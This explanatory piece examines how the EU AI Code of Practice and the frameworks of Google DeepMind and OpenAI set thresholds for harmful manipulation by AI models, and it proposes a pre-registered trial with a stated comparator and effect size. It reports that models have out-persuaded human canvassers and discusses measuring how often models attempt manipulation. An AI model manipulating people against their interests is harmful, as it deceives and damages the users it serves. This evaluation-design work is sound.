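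The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code leaves companies to define the levels of risk they will accept.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. No trial can ethically cause the "significant harm" that the Act's ban requires, so trials can only provide indirect evidence. Partly for this reason, they also measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, which a developer can observe before anyone gets hurt.

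### What result would cross a threshold?

Neither Google's framework nor the EU Code specifies a trial result that would count as too persuasive. Google's wording, "systematically and substantially", doesn't specify a number of points, a comparator or a length of follow-up. Google DeepMind must have some standard for its alert threshold, since it reports that its models fall below that threshold, but its accounts of the Gemini results don't give the value. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an odds ratio of 3.6 was close to the threshold.

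OpenAI's 2023 framework was more concrete. Its highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. This at least specifies a kind of outcome, but "almost anyone" is such a high bar that a model could do enormous damage long before reaching it.

The threshold could instead be persuading people better than professionals do. Models have already met it in text conversations, where they beat canvassers at changing views on policy and at raising money for charity. Meeting this threshold would be a sensible reason to study a model more closely, but a poor reason by itself to stop a release, because those trials didn't measure harmful acts.

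For outsiders to be able to check a threshold, the developer would have to state the outcome, the comparator and the size of effect in advance. For instance, a developer could measure how often people choose the worse savings plan after talking with the new model, run with its most effective prompt, and compare that with how often they do so after talking with skilled human persuaders or an older model whose risks the developer already understands. The result would trigger an alert unless the whole 95% interval for the new model's lead was below 5 percentage points.

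If the two persuaders were in fact equally effective and about half of people chose the worse plan, the developer would need roughly 1,600 people per arm for an 80% chance of passing, and a large company could easily afford a trial of that size.

The 5-point limit would still be a judgement. To justify it, the developer would have to estimate how many people a fraudster or a campaign could reach with the model, and how much harm each success would cause. The developer would also have to allow for vulnerable people and for better prompts that appear after release. Those estimates would be very uncertain, but publishing them would let others see which assumptions the decision depends on.
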